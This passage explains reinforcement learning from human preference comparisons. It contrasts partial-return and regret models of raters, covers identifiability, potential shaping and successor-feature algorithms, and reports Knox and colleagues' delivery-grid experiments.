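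This matters in what Knox and colleagues call variable-horizon tasks, where at least one state has possible futures of different lengths. Tasks that end at success or failure are usually of this kind. If every episode instead lasts 100 steps whatever the agent does, adding 2 to every reward raises every total by 200 and doesn't change the best policy. Adding a constant doesn't change the best policy in tasks that never end, either.

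The route example shows that both problems can affect the same task. With logistic errors, comparisons can distinguish a step reward of −4 from one of −6, because the gap to the quitting reward of −10 is 6 in the first case and 4 in the second. But subtracting 3 from every reward in the −4 version, which gives −7 per step and −13 for quitting, leaves the gap at 6 and makes quitting the better choice.

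Regret-based comparisons can distinguish rewards that differ by such a shift, because regret has a natural zero. In every state, the best action has zero regret, whatever the rewards. In the corridor with a discount of γ = 0.9, which keeps the total finite, walking around forever at +1 per step is worth 10. Stepping into the goal from cell 1 earns 1 and ends the episode, so it has a regret of 9. With the original reward of −1, the same step has a regret of 0. Raters with the two rewards would therefore give opposite answers when the agent faces the goal.

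Preferences based on partial return can reveal a constant added to the reward for every ordinary step if some other steps have a reward fixed at 0. Knox and colleagues suggest treating the end of an episode as a state that the agent never leaves, with a reward of 0 for each step there, and including some clips that continue past the end. For example, a three-step clip could show the agent stepping from cell 1 into the goal and remaining there for two steps. Under the true reward, its partial return is −1, compared with −3 for three steps elsewhere in the corridor, so the rater prefers it with a probability of 0.88. If ordinary steps earned +1, the partial returns would be 1 and 3, and the probability would be 0.12.

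Knox and colleagues describe this as an imperfect fix. It adds information that the comparisons don't contain, and it assumes that raters place no value on the time after an episode. A rater who thinks a robot will go on to other useful work may value that time.

Earlier systems chose among shifted rewards in other ways. Some normalized the learned reward, and others limited its range or penalized large parameters in the network. Many researchers also force every episode to the same length. Each of these methods selects one reward function, but Knox and colleagues complain that the papers don't discuss the assumptions about the task behind that choice. In the corridor, for example, centering the rewards on zero would make every step worth 0 and leave the agent no reason to reach the goal.

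### The discount factor in one-step clips

The remaining failure concerns the discount factor γ, which the definition requires the program to learn along with the reward. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 3 now, or get nothing now and 4 one step later. Waiting is worth 3.6 if γ is 0.9, so the agent should wait, but only 2.8 if γ is 0.7, so it should take the 3.

Discounting begins with the second step of a segment, so the partial return of a one-step clip is its reward. A rater who follows partial return compares rewards of 3 and 0, and has a 0.95 probability of preferring the clip in which the agent takes the money, whatever γ is. A rater who follows regret has a 0.65 probability of preferring the clip in which the agent waits if γ is 0.9, and a 0.45 probability if γ is 0.7, because the value of waiting includes the discounted reward of 4.

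In their 2023 paper, Knox and colleagues note that the case of one-step clips includes the best-known language models trained on human preferences, since a whole response counts as a single action. They add that the developers of these models train them as if γ were 0, which ignores everything after the current response. Knox and colleagues call this choice unexplained for a chatbot that holds conversations over many turns.

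This is the easiest failure to repair, since the designer can tell the program what γ is. Skalse and colleagues assume throughout that the program is given γ. This fix doesn't help a designer who doesn't know how the rater weighs the future, but the theorem on regret doesn't fully solve that problem either. It guarantees a reward and discount factor that together produce the right behavior, and with one-step clips many values of γ can satisfy this guarantee.

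### With the repairs in place

Partial return is unidentifiable only because the definition covers error-free raters, tasks of varying length and unknown discount factors. Excluding these cases changes how it compares with regret. The following table combines the two groups' results for one-step clips when the program knows γ and the scale of any logistic errors.

| What the rater scores | Errors | What unlimited comparisons determine |
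|---|---|---|
| Partial return | None | The order of the rewards |
| Partial return | Logistic | The rewards, except for a constant added to all of them |
| Partial return, with a reward of 0 after the end | Logistic | The rewards themselves |
| Regret | None | The optimal actions, and the order of the others by cost |
| Regret | Logistic | The optimal advantage of every action |

With all its repairs, partial return reveals more than regret does. Skalse and colleagues prove a version of this for comparisons between segments of any length, including empty segments, in which the agent does nothing. An empty segment has a partial return of 0, so the preference between it and a single step reveals the step's reward. In the corridor, the rater would choose the step over nothing with probability 0.269, and the log odds, log(0.269/0.731), equal the step's reward of −1. The program can do this for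 every transition possible in the task.

It's hard to imagine a person answering such questions, since an empty clip has nothing to watch. Knox and colleagues compare only segments of equal length, as most experiments do, so the constant shift is a problem for them but not for Skalse and colleagues. The assumption of zero reward after an episode ends serves the same purpose as the empty clip, and Skalse and colleagues also make this assumption in their definition of a terminal state.

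Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, describe the shift as the only ambiguity in ordinary learning from comparisons, and they study episodes of fixed length, where it does no harm. They question the assumption, shared by all the proofs above, that one number can express how good a clip is. A rater who cares about both speed and safety may refuse to choose between a fast, risky drive and a slow, careful one. Drago and colleagues treat the refusal as information about a conflict between goals. With more than one goal, the best-fitting reward is harder to find, because the loss no longer has the bowl shape that guides a search to its lowest point.

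The theorem shows that regret comparisons require weaker assumptions about the rater's errors, the length of the task and the discount factor to reveal the best behavior than partial return comparisons do. Designers often can't check these assumptions. The theorem doesn't establish that regret is the more informative model in general, because partial return comparisons reveal the reward function itself when their stricter conditions hold.

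### Different rewards with the same regret

Regret comparisons can't recover the reward function even with unlimited data and perfectly logistic errors. The proof starts by defining a new reward function r′ as the optimal advantage function A*ᵣ under the true reward r.

- The best immediate reward in every state is now 0 and none is positive, so V* under r′ is 0 everywhere.
- Hence Q* under r′ is A*ᵣ(s,a) + γ · 0 = A*ᵣ(s,a), and subtracting V* = 0 leaves an optimal advantage of A*ᵣ(s,a), the same as under r.

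Every segment therefore has the same regret under both reward functions, so the regret model predicts the same answer to every question, provided that the segment's own steps are discounted alike. In the corridor, r′ is 0 for a step right, −2 for a step left and −1 for a step left against the wall. Knox and colleagues (2023) use this equivalence to explain why a partial-return program can still learn good behavior from regret-based preferences.

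A*ᵣ is one of many reward functions with the same advantages as r. Potential shaping replaces r(s,a,s′) with r(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state, with 0 for terminal states. This leaves all advantages unchanged. Shaping with V*, as described earlier, gives a reward whose average over the possible next states is A*ᵣ. For the step right from cell 3, the shaped reward is −1 + (−2) − (−3) = 0.

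Skalse and colleagues prove that the advantages determine the reward up to potential shaping and changes that move reward between an action's possible results without altering the average. For example, suppose one gamble gives a reward of 11 or −10 and another gives 1 or 0, each with equal odds. Both have an expected reward of 0.5, so a rater who follows regret treats them identically, though a person might prefer not to risk the −10.

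The same limits apply to a program that learns by watching an expert. One common model assumes that the expert chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp A*(s,a), apart from a scale factor, and Skalse and colleagues show that this behavior leaves exactly the same ambiguity about the reward as the advantages do. The ambiguity also appears in a related model, in which experts maximize reward plus a bonus for randomness. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that rewards for state-action pairs remain ambiguous up to shaping "regardless of how rich the data is", and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result beyond tasks with finitely many states and actions. Regret comparisons thus have the same strengths and weaknesses as good demonstrations, but the rater doesn't have to be able to perform the task.

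The ambiguity is harmless when choosing a policy in the same task. Potential shaping changes the expected return of every policy by the same amount, so it preserves their whole ranking, including the order of the bad ones. Recovering the whole ranking is more than the definition of identifiability requires, and it depends on informative errors. Without them, a program learns the order of mistakes but not their sizes. Suppose one episode in the corridor includes a single step left in the open, with a true cost of 2, and another includes three steps left against the wall, with a total true cost of 3. Error-free comparisons of one-step clips are equally consistent with costs of 10 for the step in the open and 1 for each step against the wall, which would make the first episode much worse than the second.

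Real learning algorithms often stop short of an optimal policy, so Skalse and colleagues suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the whole ranking of policies. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that knowing the optimal actions is not enough to determine this ranking. In all but the smallest tasks, uncountably many reward functions share the same optimal actions but rank the policies differently.

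### When the environment changes

The difference between r and A*ᵣ starts to matter when someone uses the learned reward in a new setting. Suppose a door opens in the left-hand wall of the corridor, so that a step left from cell 6 also ends the episode. An agent in cell 5 is now two steps from the door and five from the goal. Under the true reward, leaving by the door gives a total of −2 and walking to the goal gives −5, so the agent goes left. Because A*ᵣ still reflects the corridor without the door, it gives the two steps left rewards of −2 and −1 and each step right a reward of 0, so an agent trained on it walks to the goal.

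*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) states that the advantage function can replace the reward for comparing policies under one fixed set of transition probabilities, provided those probabilities are correct. Knox and colleagues likewise say that one reason to want a reward function instead of an advantage function is that it performs better when the transitions change. Their theorem doesn't guarantee that a program using the regret model will find a reward function, because the advantage function A*ᵣ fits the comparisons as well as the reward r does.

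The gamble can go wrong in a similar way. An agent that has learned payoffs of 1 and 0 instead of 11 and −10 acts correctly while the odds are even. If the chance of winning falls to 20%, the true expected reward of the risky action is −5.8, but its expected reward under the learned payoffs is +0.2, so the agent keeps gambling.

Skalse and colleagues prove a much stronger result. Wherever an action's transition probabilities differ between the old and new environments, a reward function that fits the old data perfectly can give that action any expected reward in the new one. The theorem applies to every data source a program could compute from Q-values, including regret comparisons. It relies on rewards that depend on the state the agent ends up in. If rewards depend only on the state and action, the theorem no longer holds, but shaping can still mislead the agent, as in the corridor with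 the door.

Comparisons from several environments would remove some of the ambiguity. If raters also saw clips from the corridor with the door, they would prefer a step left from cell 5 to a step right, while A*ᵣ from the old corridor predicts the opposite. Skalse and colleagues suggest combining data from different environments, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* lists extra environments among the ways to identify a reward.

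*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests the idea with demonstrations. Its algorithm has an expert perform under each set of transition probabilities in turn, then repeatedly picks the set expected to yield the most information. The learned reward carries over to every environment in the collection. In new environments, some error remains from aspects of the reward that none of the demonstrations tested. The study covers small tasks with linear rewards and does not use comparisons, so it is an open question whether raters could supply the same information.

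The designer can also restrict the candidate rewards, for example to those that give every step in the corridor the same value. This rules out A*ᵣ, which treats left and right differently. If the reward is −k per step, a step left in the open has a regret of 2k, so a 0.88 probability that the rater prefers the step right implies that k is 1. The program then recovers the true reward and will use the door when it opens. This works only if the true reward is among the candidates, and the designer may not be able to tell from the comparisons when it isn't.

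## Learning a reward function from regret with successor features

A program that learns from regret has to compute optimal values for a reward function that it is still learning. It starts with a guess, r̂, predicts the rater's choices and changes r̂ slightly to lower the loss, repeating this thousands of times. With partial return, each prediction only requires adding up r̂ over two clips. With regret, each prediction requires V* and Q* under the current r̂. These depend on the best policy for r̂, which can change whenever r̂ does, as it did when the corridor's reward went from −1 per step to +1. Knox and colleagues trained their regret model for 5,000 passes through the data, so an exact method would have had to solve the task at least 5,000 times to learn one reward function.

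### The same problem in inverse reinforcement learning

Programs that infer a reward function from an expert's demonstrations have the same difficulty. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the usual algorithm as two nested loops. The outer loop adjusts the reward estimate so that the behavior it produces looks more like the expert's. The inner loop finds that behavior by solving a whole reinforcement learning problem after each adjustment. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019) reports that a standard Bayesian method needs more than ten hours of training to generate a single candidate reward function for an Atari game.

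Researchers have found several ways to reduce this computation. Cooke, Klyne and Zhang (2023), in *Toward Computationally Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Reward Shaping*, propose adding potential shaping to each reward estimate, so that the agent doesn't have to plan as far ahead to find the same optimal policies. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, replace the two loops with one. They also criticize faster methods that estimate the policy well but the reward badly, because predicting the best policy after the transitions change, as when a door opens in the corridor, requires an accurate reward.

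An optimal demonstration by an expert implies that no other segment is better, so Knox and colleagues liken it to a very large set of regret-based comparisons in which the demonstrated segment wins or ties every time. They take the progress of inverse reinforcement learning, which learns from such demonstrations, as a reason to expect that regret can be made practical too. Their own shortcut for computing regret, though, comes from research on agents that switch between tasks.

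### Successor features

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents whose rewards change while the transitions stay the same. One of their examples is a producer with a stable production line and fluctuating prices. Similarly, each time a program adjusts r̂, the rewards change but the transitions do not.

Their method separates what a policy does from how much it is worth. It assumes that the reward for a transition is a weighted sum of features:

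r(s, a, s′) = φ(s, a, s′) · w.

Here φ is a list of numbers describing the transition, w is a list of weights, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The successor features of a policy π are the expected totals of each feature if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows π:

ψ^π(s, a) = E[ Σ γᵗ φₜ ].

The value of the policy is then Q^π(s,a) = ψ^π(s,a) · w. Since ψ^π doesn't depend on the weights w, the program can compute it once and reuse it for every reward function built from the same features.

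Suppose cell 4 of the corridor becomes a pit, and falling in ends the episode. Three features count steps taken, arrivals at the goal and falls into the pit, and there is no discounting. From cell 3, a policy of always stepping right takes three steps and reaches the goal, so its totals are (3, 1, 0). Always stepping left takes one step and falls into the pit, so its totals are (1, 0, 1). The program can now compute the value of both policies under any weights.

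| Weights for step, goal and pit | Always right | Always left | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 10, −10) | −3 + 10 = 7 | −1 − 10 = −11 | 7 |
| (−10, 10, −5) | −30 + 10 = −20 | −10 − 5 = −15 | −15 |

The agent should walk to the goal under the first weights, but under the second, the penalty for each step is so large that it should jump into the pit to end the episode early.

The better policy can differ from cell to cell. With the second weights, always stepping right is worth −10 from cell 2 and always stepping left is worth −25. An agent that compares the values of both policies in each cell would therefore step left from cell 3 and right from cells 1 and 2, which is better overall than following either policy alone. Barreto and colleagues call this generalized policy improvement, and they proved that if the stored values are exact, the agent never does worse than any of the policies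 it uses. In a series of 250 navigation tasks with changing rewards, their agent earned more than twice the average return of another method that reused old policies.

### The algorithm line by line

Knox and colleagues use the same maximum to estimate regret. No policy does better than an optimal one, so the values of the best stored policy are lower bounds on V* and Q*. Their Algorithm 1 uses these lower bounds as estimates.

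1. Line 1 takes in a set of policies, and line 2 creates an empty store.
2. Lines 3 to 7 go through the policies one at a time. For each, the program estimates the successor features of every state and action, ψ_Q, and of every state, ψ_V, and stores them. The features of a state are the average over its actions, weighted by how often the policy takes each one.
3. Lines 8 to 10 adjust the weights w to lower the cross-entropy loss, and repeat until some stopping rule is met. To predict each label, the program uses the current w to turn the stored features into estimates Ṽ and Q̃, adds up Ṽ(s) − Q̃(s,a) over each segment, and puts the two estimated regrets into the logistic rule.
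4. Line 11 returns the learned weights.

In the third step, the program uses a smoothed maximum so that standard gradient-based tools can adjust the weights. If vᵢ is the value of stored policy i in state s, the estimate is an average that leans heavily toward the largest value:

Ṽ(s) = Σ pᵢ vᵢ, where pᵢ = exp(vᵢ/T) / Σ exp(vⱼ/T).

The temperature T controls how strongly the weighting favors policies with higher values. Knox and colleagues set T to 0.001, so a policy whose value is 0.01 higher than another's gets about 22,000 times the weight. They call the weighting a softmax, and the formula above is the standard softmax formula, but their paper raises each value to the power 1/T instead of using an exponential. This is probably a misprint, because values in their task are often negative, and raising −3 and −11 to the 1,000th power would give far more weight to −11, the worse value.

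Suppose a rater compares two one-step clips from cell 3 and prefers the step right to the step left into the pit. The program has stored both policies, and its current weights are (−10, 10, −5). The estimated regret is 5 for the step right and 0 for the step left, so the predicted probability of the rater's choice is 0.007 and the loss is 5.0. The features that follow the two steps differ by (3, 1, 0) − (1, 0, 1) = (2, 1, −1). To lower the loss, the program therefore raises the weight of a step by 2 for every 1 it adds to the weight of the goal and subtracts from the weight of the pit. The label changes the goal's weight even though neither clip shows the agent reaching the goal. Under partial return, the same label would change only the pit's weight, because the clips differ only in the fall.

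After training, Knox and colleagues find the agent's policy by value iteration, a standard method that repeatedly updates the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. This step doesn't use the stored policies, so although a poor estimate of regret can distort the learned weights, it doesn't limit how well the agent pursues the reward those weights describe.

### Seventy policies for a delivery van

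The team tested the algorithm on a task in which a van crosses a ten-by-ten grid to a destination. The reward has six features, covering things such as road surfaces, coins and sheep. To build the set of policies, a program followed a simple procedure:

- It picked each of the six weights at random from −50, −10, −2, −1, 0, 1, 5, 10 and 50.
- It used value iteration to find the best policy for those weights, with ties between actions broken evenly at random, and computed that policy's successor features.
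- It kept the policy if its successor features differed from all the earlier ones.
- It stopped after 300 draws in a row had produced nothing new.

There are 531,441 possible combinations of weights, but the procedure ended with only 70 policies. Knox and colleagues then removed any policy that was optimal for the true reward, since a designer who doesn't know the reward is unlikely to already have its optimal policy. This makes the test harder, but perhaps not by much, because the procedure counts two policies as different even if they differ in only one cell. A policy almost identical to the best one could therefore have stayed in the set.

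Because the van never has to finish, a policy can drive around forever at −1 per step, for a total reward of minus infinity. The team therefore used a discount factor of 0.999 when computing values and successor features, which limits that total to −1,000 and barely affects a policy that finishes quickly.

To build the set, the program had to solve the task for every draw. Counting the 300 draws at the end that added nothing, it must have solved the task at least 370 times. That is still far fewer than 5,000, and the program can reuse the same successor features for every new set of comparisons in that task.

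### What the program needs to know

Learning a reward function from regret this way requires more than a set of labeled clips. The table compares its requirements with those of learning from partial return, excluding what the agent needs afterward to learn a policy.

| Requirement | Use in the regret algorithm | Needed with partial return? |
|---|---|---|
| Transition probabilities, or a simulator or data to learn from | Computing successor features | No |
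| Reward features | Describing each transition | No, a neural network can work from raw observations |
| A reward that is linear in those features | Turning totals into values | No |
| A varied set of policies | Estimating V* and Q* | No |
| A discount factor | Totaling features over time | Only for clips longer than one step |

The first requirement adds little extra burden, because the agent will need a simulator or some experience of the task anyway. Successor features satisfy a Bellman equation, as ordinary values do, so any reinforcement learning method can in principle learn them, as Barreto and colleagues note.

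The features are harder to supply. A designer who can't write down a reward function may still be able to list what it depends on. That list is short for a delivery van, but it is much less clear which functions of a robot's sensor readings would describe a well-scrambled egg. If the list leaves out something the rater cares about, no choice of weights can represent the rater's reward, and collecting more comparisons won't help.

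The discount factor can also cause problems in larger tasks. Knox and colleagues observe that deep reinforcement learning often needs a lower discount factor than the task's true one, and they chose simple tasks partly to avoid this. They hope the limitation is temporary.

Their experiments also relied on knowing the true reward, which a designer wouldn't know. The team chose the learning rate, the temperature and the length of training using preferences simulated from the true reward in the delivery task. They tuned the partial-return model on simulated preferences too, so this doesn't obviously favor regret, but someone with a new task would have to find settings some other way.

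### When no stored policy is good enough

If the set lacks a good policy for the current weights, the program underestimates the optimal values. The smoothed maximum lowers the estimates slightly further, since an average can't exceed the largest value in it. These errors can favor one action over another, though they would do little harm if they were the same everywhere.

In the corridor with the pit, if the rater's true weights are (−1, 10, −10) and the only stored policy always steps left, the program estimates V*(3) as −11, when it is really 7. It values a step right from cell 3 at −13, because under the stored policy the agent would then turn around and fall into the pit two steps later. The estimated regret is therefore 2 for the step right and 0 for the step left, while the true figures are 0 and 18. Even with the correct weights, the program assigns a probability of 0.88 to the rater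 preferring that the agent fall into the pit.

If the rater prefers the step right, as we would expect, the program has to change the weights to fit that preference. In the program's calculation, both moves lead to the pit, and the only difference is that stepping right takes two more steps to get there. The program will therefore raise the weight of a step until taking steps becomes desirable. An agent trained on that reward may pace back and forth in the corridor indefinitely.

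Estimated regret can also be negative, which is impossible for true regret. Suppose instead that the stored policy steps left from cell 3 and right from cells 1 and 2. An agent following this policy from cell 3 falls into the pit, so the estimate of V*(3) is again −11. But if the agent first steps right and then follows the policy, it reaches the goal, so the estimate of Q*(3, right) is 7. The estimated regret of the step right is −11 − 7 = −18.

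This happens because the algorithm maximizes V and Q separately, and only Q allows for one action that no stored policy would take. Barreto and colleagues make the related point that the largest of several policies' action values is generally not the value function of any one policy. The error in V cancels when both clips start in cell 3 and last one step, so that comparison is correct, but it doesn't cancel when the clips start in different cells. A step right from cell 2 is as good as one from cell 3, but the estimated regret of the step from cell 2 is 0, so the program would assign a probability close to 1 to the rater preferring the step from cell 3.

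A simple way to rule out negative regret is to estimate V*(s) as the largest Q̃(s,a) over the actions available in s. In the example this gives 7, the correct value. The estimate is still never too high (apart from errors in the successor features), and it is at least as close to the truth as the maximum over the stored policies' V. The published algorithm doesn't use this estimate, which wouldn't help if the only stored policy always stepped left.

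A larger set makes both errors less likely. Barreto and colleagues proved a limit on how much an agent can lose by combining stored policies instead of following the best one. With exact successor features, the loss is at most

2/(1 − γ) × φ_max × (distance from the current weights to the nearest weights already solved),

where φ_max is the size of the largest feature vector. So it helps to have solved a similar task before. As a guarantee, however, the bound is very loose here, because with γ at 0.999 the first factor is 2,000. Distance between weights is also a crude measure of similarity. Doubling every weight produces a distant point with exactly the same optimal policies.

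### Spikes in the loss and slower training

In the delivery task, the loss repeatedly fell and then spiked, so Knox and colleagues kept the reward function that had the lowest loss at any point in training. They found no sign of overfitting with six weights, but they warn that a more complex reward would require setting aside some comparisons to check the result. They don't explain the spikes. The low temperature may contribute, because it makes the estimate switch almost completely from one stored policy to another when the weights cross a boundary, which changes the direction of the next adjustment.

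Each prediction also takes more arithmetic. For a three-step clip, partial return needs three dot products, one per step. With 70 stored policies, regret needs 70 for Ṽ and 70 for Q̃ at each step, or 420 in total. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that learning with regret is slower, but argue that the extra computing may be worthwhile if it reduces the need for human labels or produces a better reward. That is easy to accept in a small grid, where computing time matters less than raters' time. In a task where finding one policy takes hours, building the set of policies would be the main burden.

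### Nonlinear rewards and new policies

A linear reward assumption still allows a wide range of reward functions, because the features can be anything. If a task has a finite number of states and actions, every possible transition can have its own feature, which is 1 for that transition and 0 for all others. A weighted sum of these features can represent any reward function. But the delivery grid would then need roughly 400 features instead of six, and the program couldn't apply what it learned about a coin in one cell to a coin in another. So it would need more comparisons, and the learned reward wouldn't carry over to a new map.

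Knox and colleagues suggest two ways to learn the features with a neural network. The first is to train the network on other prediction problems that need no reward labels, then use the activity of its second-to-last layer as the features. The network might learn to predict the next state from the current state and action, which action led from one state to another, or how much time passed between two states. The second is to train a reward network with the partial-return model and take the features from that. This is convenient, but training a network to explain choices by partial return does not specifically encourage it to keep the information needed to compute regret.

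They recommend a varied set of policies, including some that do reasonably well under the rewards the program is likely to consider. To create the set, a designer could draw weights at random, space them on a regular grid, or train policies to imitate recorded demonstrations.

The most interesting suggestion from Knox and colleagues, which they do not test, is to add policies during learning. The program would occasionally solve the task for its current r̂ and store the successor features of the resulting policy. In the corridor with the pit, a program that had stored only the leftward policy would find the path to the goal the first time it did this with weights that made the goal worth reaching. This brings back the inner loop of inverse reinforcement learning, but the program would run it only occasionally instead of at every adjustment.

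Research on transfer between tasks also examines which policies to store, for example in *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer using Generalized Policy Updates* (2021) and *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer* (2022). The methods in these papers could be useful here, though they were designed to help agents with new tasks, not to predict raters' choices.

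### Attempts at larger tasks

Little work has gone into scaling up this algorithm. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used it again in all their reward-learning experiments, but these were also in grid worlds. *Contrastive Preference Learning*, which Knox co-wrote, calls the existing regret algorithms "brittle" because they have to follow gradients through a reward function that keeps changing. It adds that they seem unsuitable for anything more complex than the grids researchers had tested them in.

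Knox and colleagues (2022) argued that the approach could scale, and their main precedent was *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020). Its method learns features for Atari games with a neural network, freezes them, and searches for weights that explain a ranking of demonstrations. It can generate 100,000 candidate reward functions in five minutes on a laptop. An earlier version, *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, explains that once the program has computed a policy's successor features, it can find the policy's value under any candidate with a single dot product. The Atari results show that learned features can work with images from a game. But the method scores demonstrations by their total reward, so it doesn't have to estimate what an optimal agent would have done, which is the hard part of using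 regret.

Newer systems called behavioral foundation models could help with that part. *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting* (2024) defines them as agents that can produce a nearly optimal policy for any reward function in their environment without further training. Some are built on successor features, and others on the closely related forward-backward representations. A forward-backward model uses a single trained network that takes a description of the task, z, as an input, instead of storing 70 separate policies. It estimates Q*(s,a) as F(s,a,z) · z, where F is the network's output.

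Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, were the first to combine such a model with learning from comparisons. They trained it on recorded behavior without rewards, then searched for the z that best explained the raters' choices. On simulated walking, navigation and robot-hand tasks, it outperformed earlier methods that learn from a fixed dataset, often with far fewer labels. But the general-purpose model wasn't always enough. It had been trained on randomly drawn values of z, much like Knox and colleagues' weights, and the z that fit the comparisons could end up far from the clips it was supposed to describe. So the team also adjusted the networks using the same comparisons.

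Yang and colleagues, however, predict choices from partial return. They use the network to choose actions once they know z, not to measure how far a clip falls short of optimal. They could have calculated regret from the same network by subtracting F(s,a,z) · z from its highest value over the available actions. This would remove the need for hand-picked policies and hand-written features, but it would make z harder to find. With partial return and a fixed network, the loss is convex in z, whereas regret depends on F, which changes with z in complicated ways.

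No published study seems to have tried this. For example, *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) improves the choice of z, but it uses samples of the reward itself, which raters don't provide. Most later work on the regret model has avoided estimating value functions by learning a policy or an advantage function directly from the comparisons.

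## Tests with simulated preferences

The proofs assume unlimited comparisons, which no designer will ever have. To test the two preference models with limited data, Knox and colleagues replaced the raters with a program that used the true reward to label pairs of segments according to one of the models. A second program learned a reward function from the labels alone, without access to the true reward. The team then used value iteration to find the best policy for the learned reward and scored that policy on the true one.

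In the main tests, the simulated rater and the learning algorithm use the same preference model. The results therefore show how useful the labels are if raters follow that model, but not whether people do follow it. A simulated rater that follows the regret model is also given the optimal advantage of every action, while a person judging an unfamiliar robot has no comparable information. Value iteration can compute these advantages with little computation in a small grid, but robotics tasks require more. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) had to train a policy on the full reward until it converged, just to produce regret labels.

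*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* avoids partial-return labels on the grounds that they are a poorer guide to how a method would perform with real raters. This choice is sensible for testing other methods, but using it as evidence for the regret model itself would be circular.

### The delivery grids

All of the tests by Knox and colleagues use versions of the delivery task. A van moves one cell at a time in any of four directions. In the basic version, a move onto ordinary road has a reward of −1 and a move onto brick −2. A coin in the cell adds 1 and a roadblock subtracts 1. Coins stay in place after the van passes, but a coin at best cancels the negative reward for the move, so driving back and forth over one gains nothing. If the van tries to enter a house or leave the grid, it stays put and receives the reward for the surface it is on. Reaching the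 destination gives a reward of 50, hitting a sheep gives −50, and either one ends the episode. The van starts in a random cell.

For the main experiment, the team randomly generated 100 variants, 5 to 10 cells high and 3 to 15 wide. Each has one destination, worth between 0 and 50. Up to 30% of the cells end the episode in failure, with a penalty of 5, 10 or 50. Up to 80% contain an obstacle that costs an extra 2, 5 or 10, and up to 20% contain a coin. (The 2022 paper swaps the names of the rewards for success and failure, apparently by mistake, and Knox and colleagues corrected this in 2023.) Reaching the destination isn't always the best plan. If the destination is worth 0 and lies ten cells away, the van does better to end the episode at a neighboring failure cell with a penalty of 5. The program therefore has to learn roughly how large the rewards are, as well as which ones are good.

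Returns in different grids are on different scales, so the team converts them to a normalized score:

score = (V^π − V^U) / (V* − V^U).

Here V^π is the average true return of the learned policy over all starting cells, V^U is the average for a policy that picks every action at random, and V* is the average for an optimal policy. An optimal policy scores 1 and the random policy scores 0. The 2022 paper prints the denominator as V* alone, which would not generally give an optimal policy a score of 1. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give the full formula. Both teams count a score above 0.9 as near optimal.

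In the corridor, random stepping has an average return of −30.3 over the six starting cells, and the optimal policy has −3.5. An agent that wastes two steps on every trip averages −5.5 and scores 0.93, so it counts as near optimal. The threshold is easy to meet when random behavior is very bad. An agent that always steps left never reaches the goal. With the discount factor of 0.999, its return is −1,000 and it scores below −30. A few policies like that would dominate any average, so Knox and colleagues raised every score below −1 to −1 for their statistical tests.

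### One hundred grids

Each segment in the main experiment starts in a random cell and contains three random actions. Both models label the same pairs, and the number of pairs ranges from 3 to 3,000. In one version, the simulated rater always picks the segment with the better score. In the other, it makes mistakes at the rate given by the logistic rule. The learning program uses the logistic rule in both versions, since very large learned rewards bring the rule's error rate close to zero.

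Learning with regret produced near-optimal policies in more grids than learning with partial return at every dataset size, whether or not the labels contained mistakes. The following counts show how often the two models succeeded in the same grids, but the paper doesn't specify which kind of labels they come from.

| Labeled pairs | Both near optimal | Only regret | Only partial return | Neither |
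|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31 | 20 | 10 | 39 |
| 10 | 40 | 26 | 12 | 22 |
| 30 | 66 | 17 | 7 | 10 |
| 100 | 72 | 18 | 8 | 2 |
| 300 | 83 | 14 | 3 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 87 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| 3,000 | 88 | 8 | 3 | 1 |

With 100 labels, the regret model succeeded in 90 grids. The partial return model needed 1,000 labels to match that. The difference in labels needed was smaller when there were few labels, as the regret model succeeded in 66 grids with 10 labels and the partial return model succeeded in 73 with 30.

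To check whether the differences were due to luck, the team used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. It takes the difference between the two scores in each grid, ranks these differences by size and checks whether the large ones mostly favor one side. The team ran 14 tests, one for each combination of dataset size and label type. Regret was significantly better at the 5% level in 12 of them and at the 1% level in 8. The two tests that missed the 5% level used only three labels, and p was 0.115 without mistakes and 0.541 with them. After a strict correction for running 14 tests, only the six results with 300 or more labels would remain significant.

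The test uses the whole score, so it can detect differences that the counts miss. With 3,000 labels, the counts separated the two models in 11 grids, and regret won 8 of them. A fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven 23% of the time, but the test on the full scores gave a p-value of 0.001 or lower. So with plenty of labels, regret has a reliable advantage, but in most grids both models lead to good policies and regret's is only slightly better.

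The advantage probably arises because most three-step segments never reach anything important. In the corridor, only one random three-step segment in six reaches the goal, and in a grid of 150 cells the destination is usually much harder to reach. Segments that miss the destination provide no direct information about its value under partial return, but they can under regret, as in the earlier example of the corridor with the pit.

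However, the regret program relies on successor features, which encode how the cells connect, to use that information. The experiment therefore compares two combinations of a label type and a program suited to it. Some of regret's advantage, especially with few labels, may come from the extra information built into its program.

### Longer segments

If short segments put partial return at a disadvantage, longer ones should help it. Knox and colleagues repeated the experiment with segments of 1 to 20 steps, on 30 or 100 grids (the paper gives both numbers). When the rater made no mistakes, regret did better at every length up to 6. At 10 steps it did better or about equally well, depending on the number of labels. At 20 steps the two were similar, with partial return sometimes slightly ahead. With logistic mistakes, regret generally did better, though partial return was occasionally marginally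 ahead, and its results varied more.

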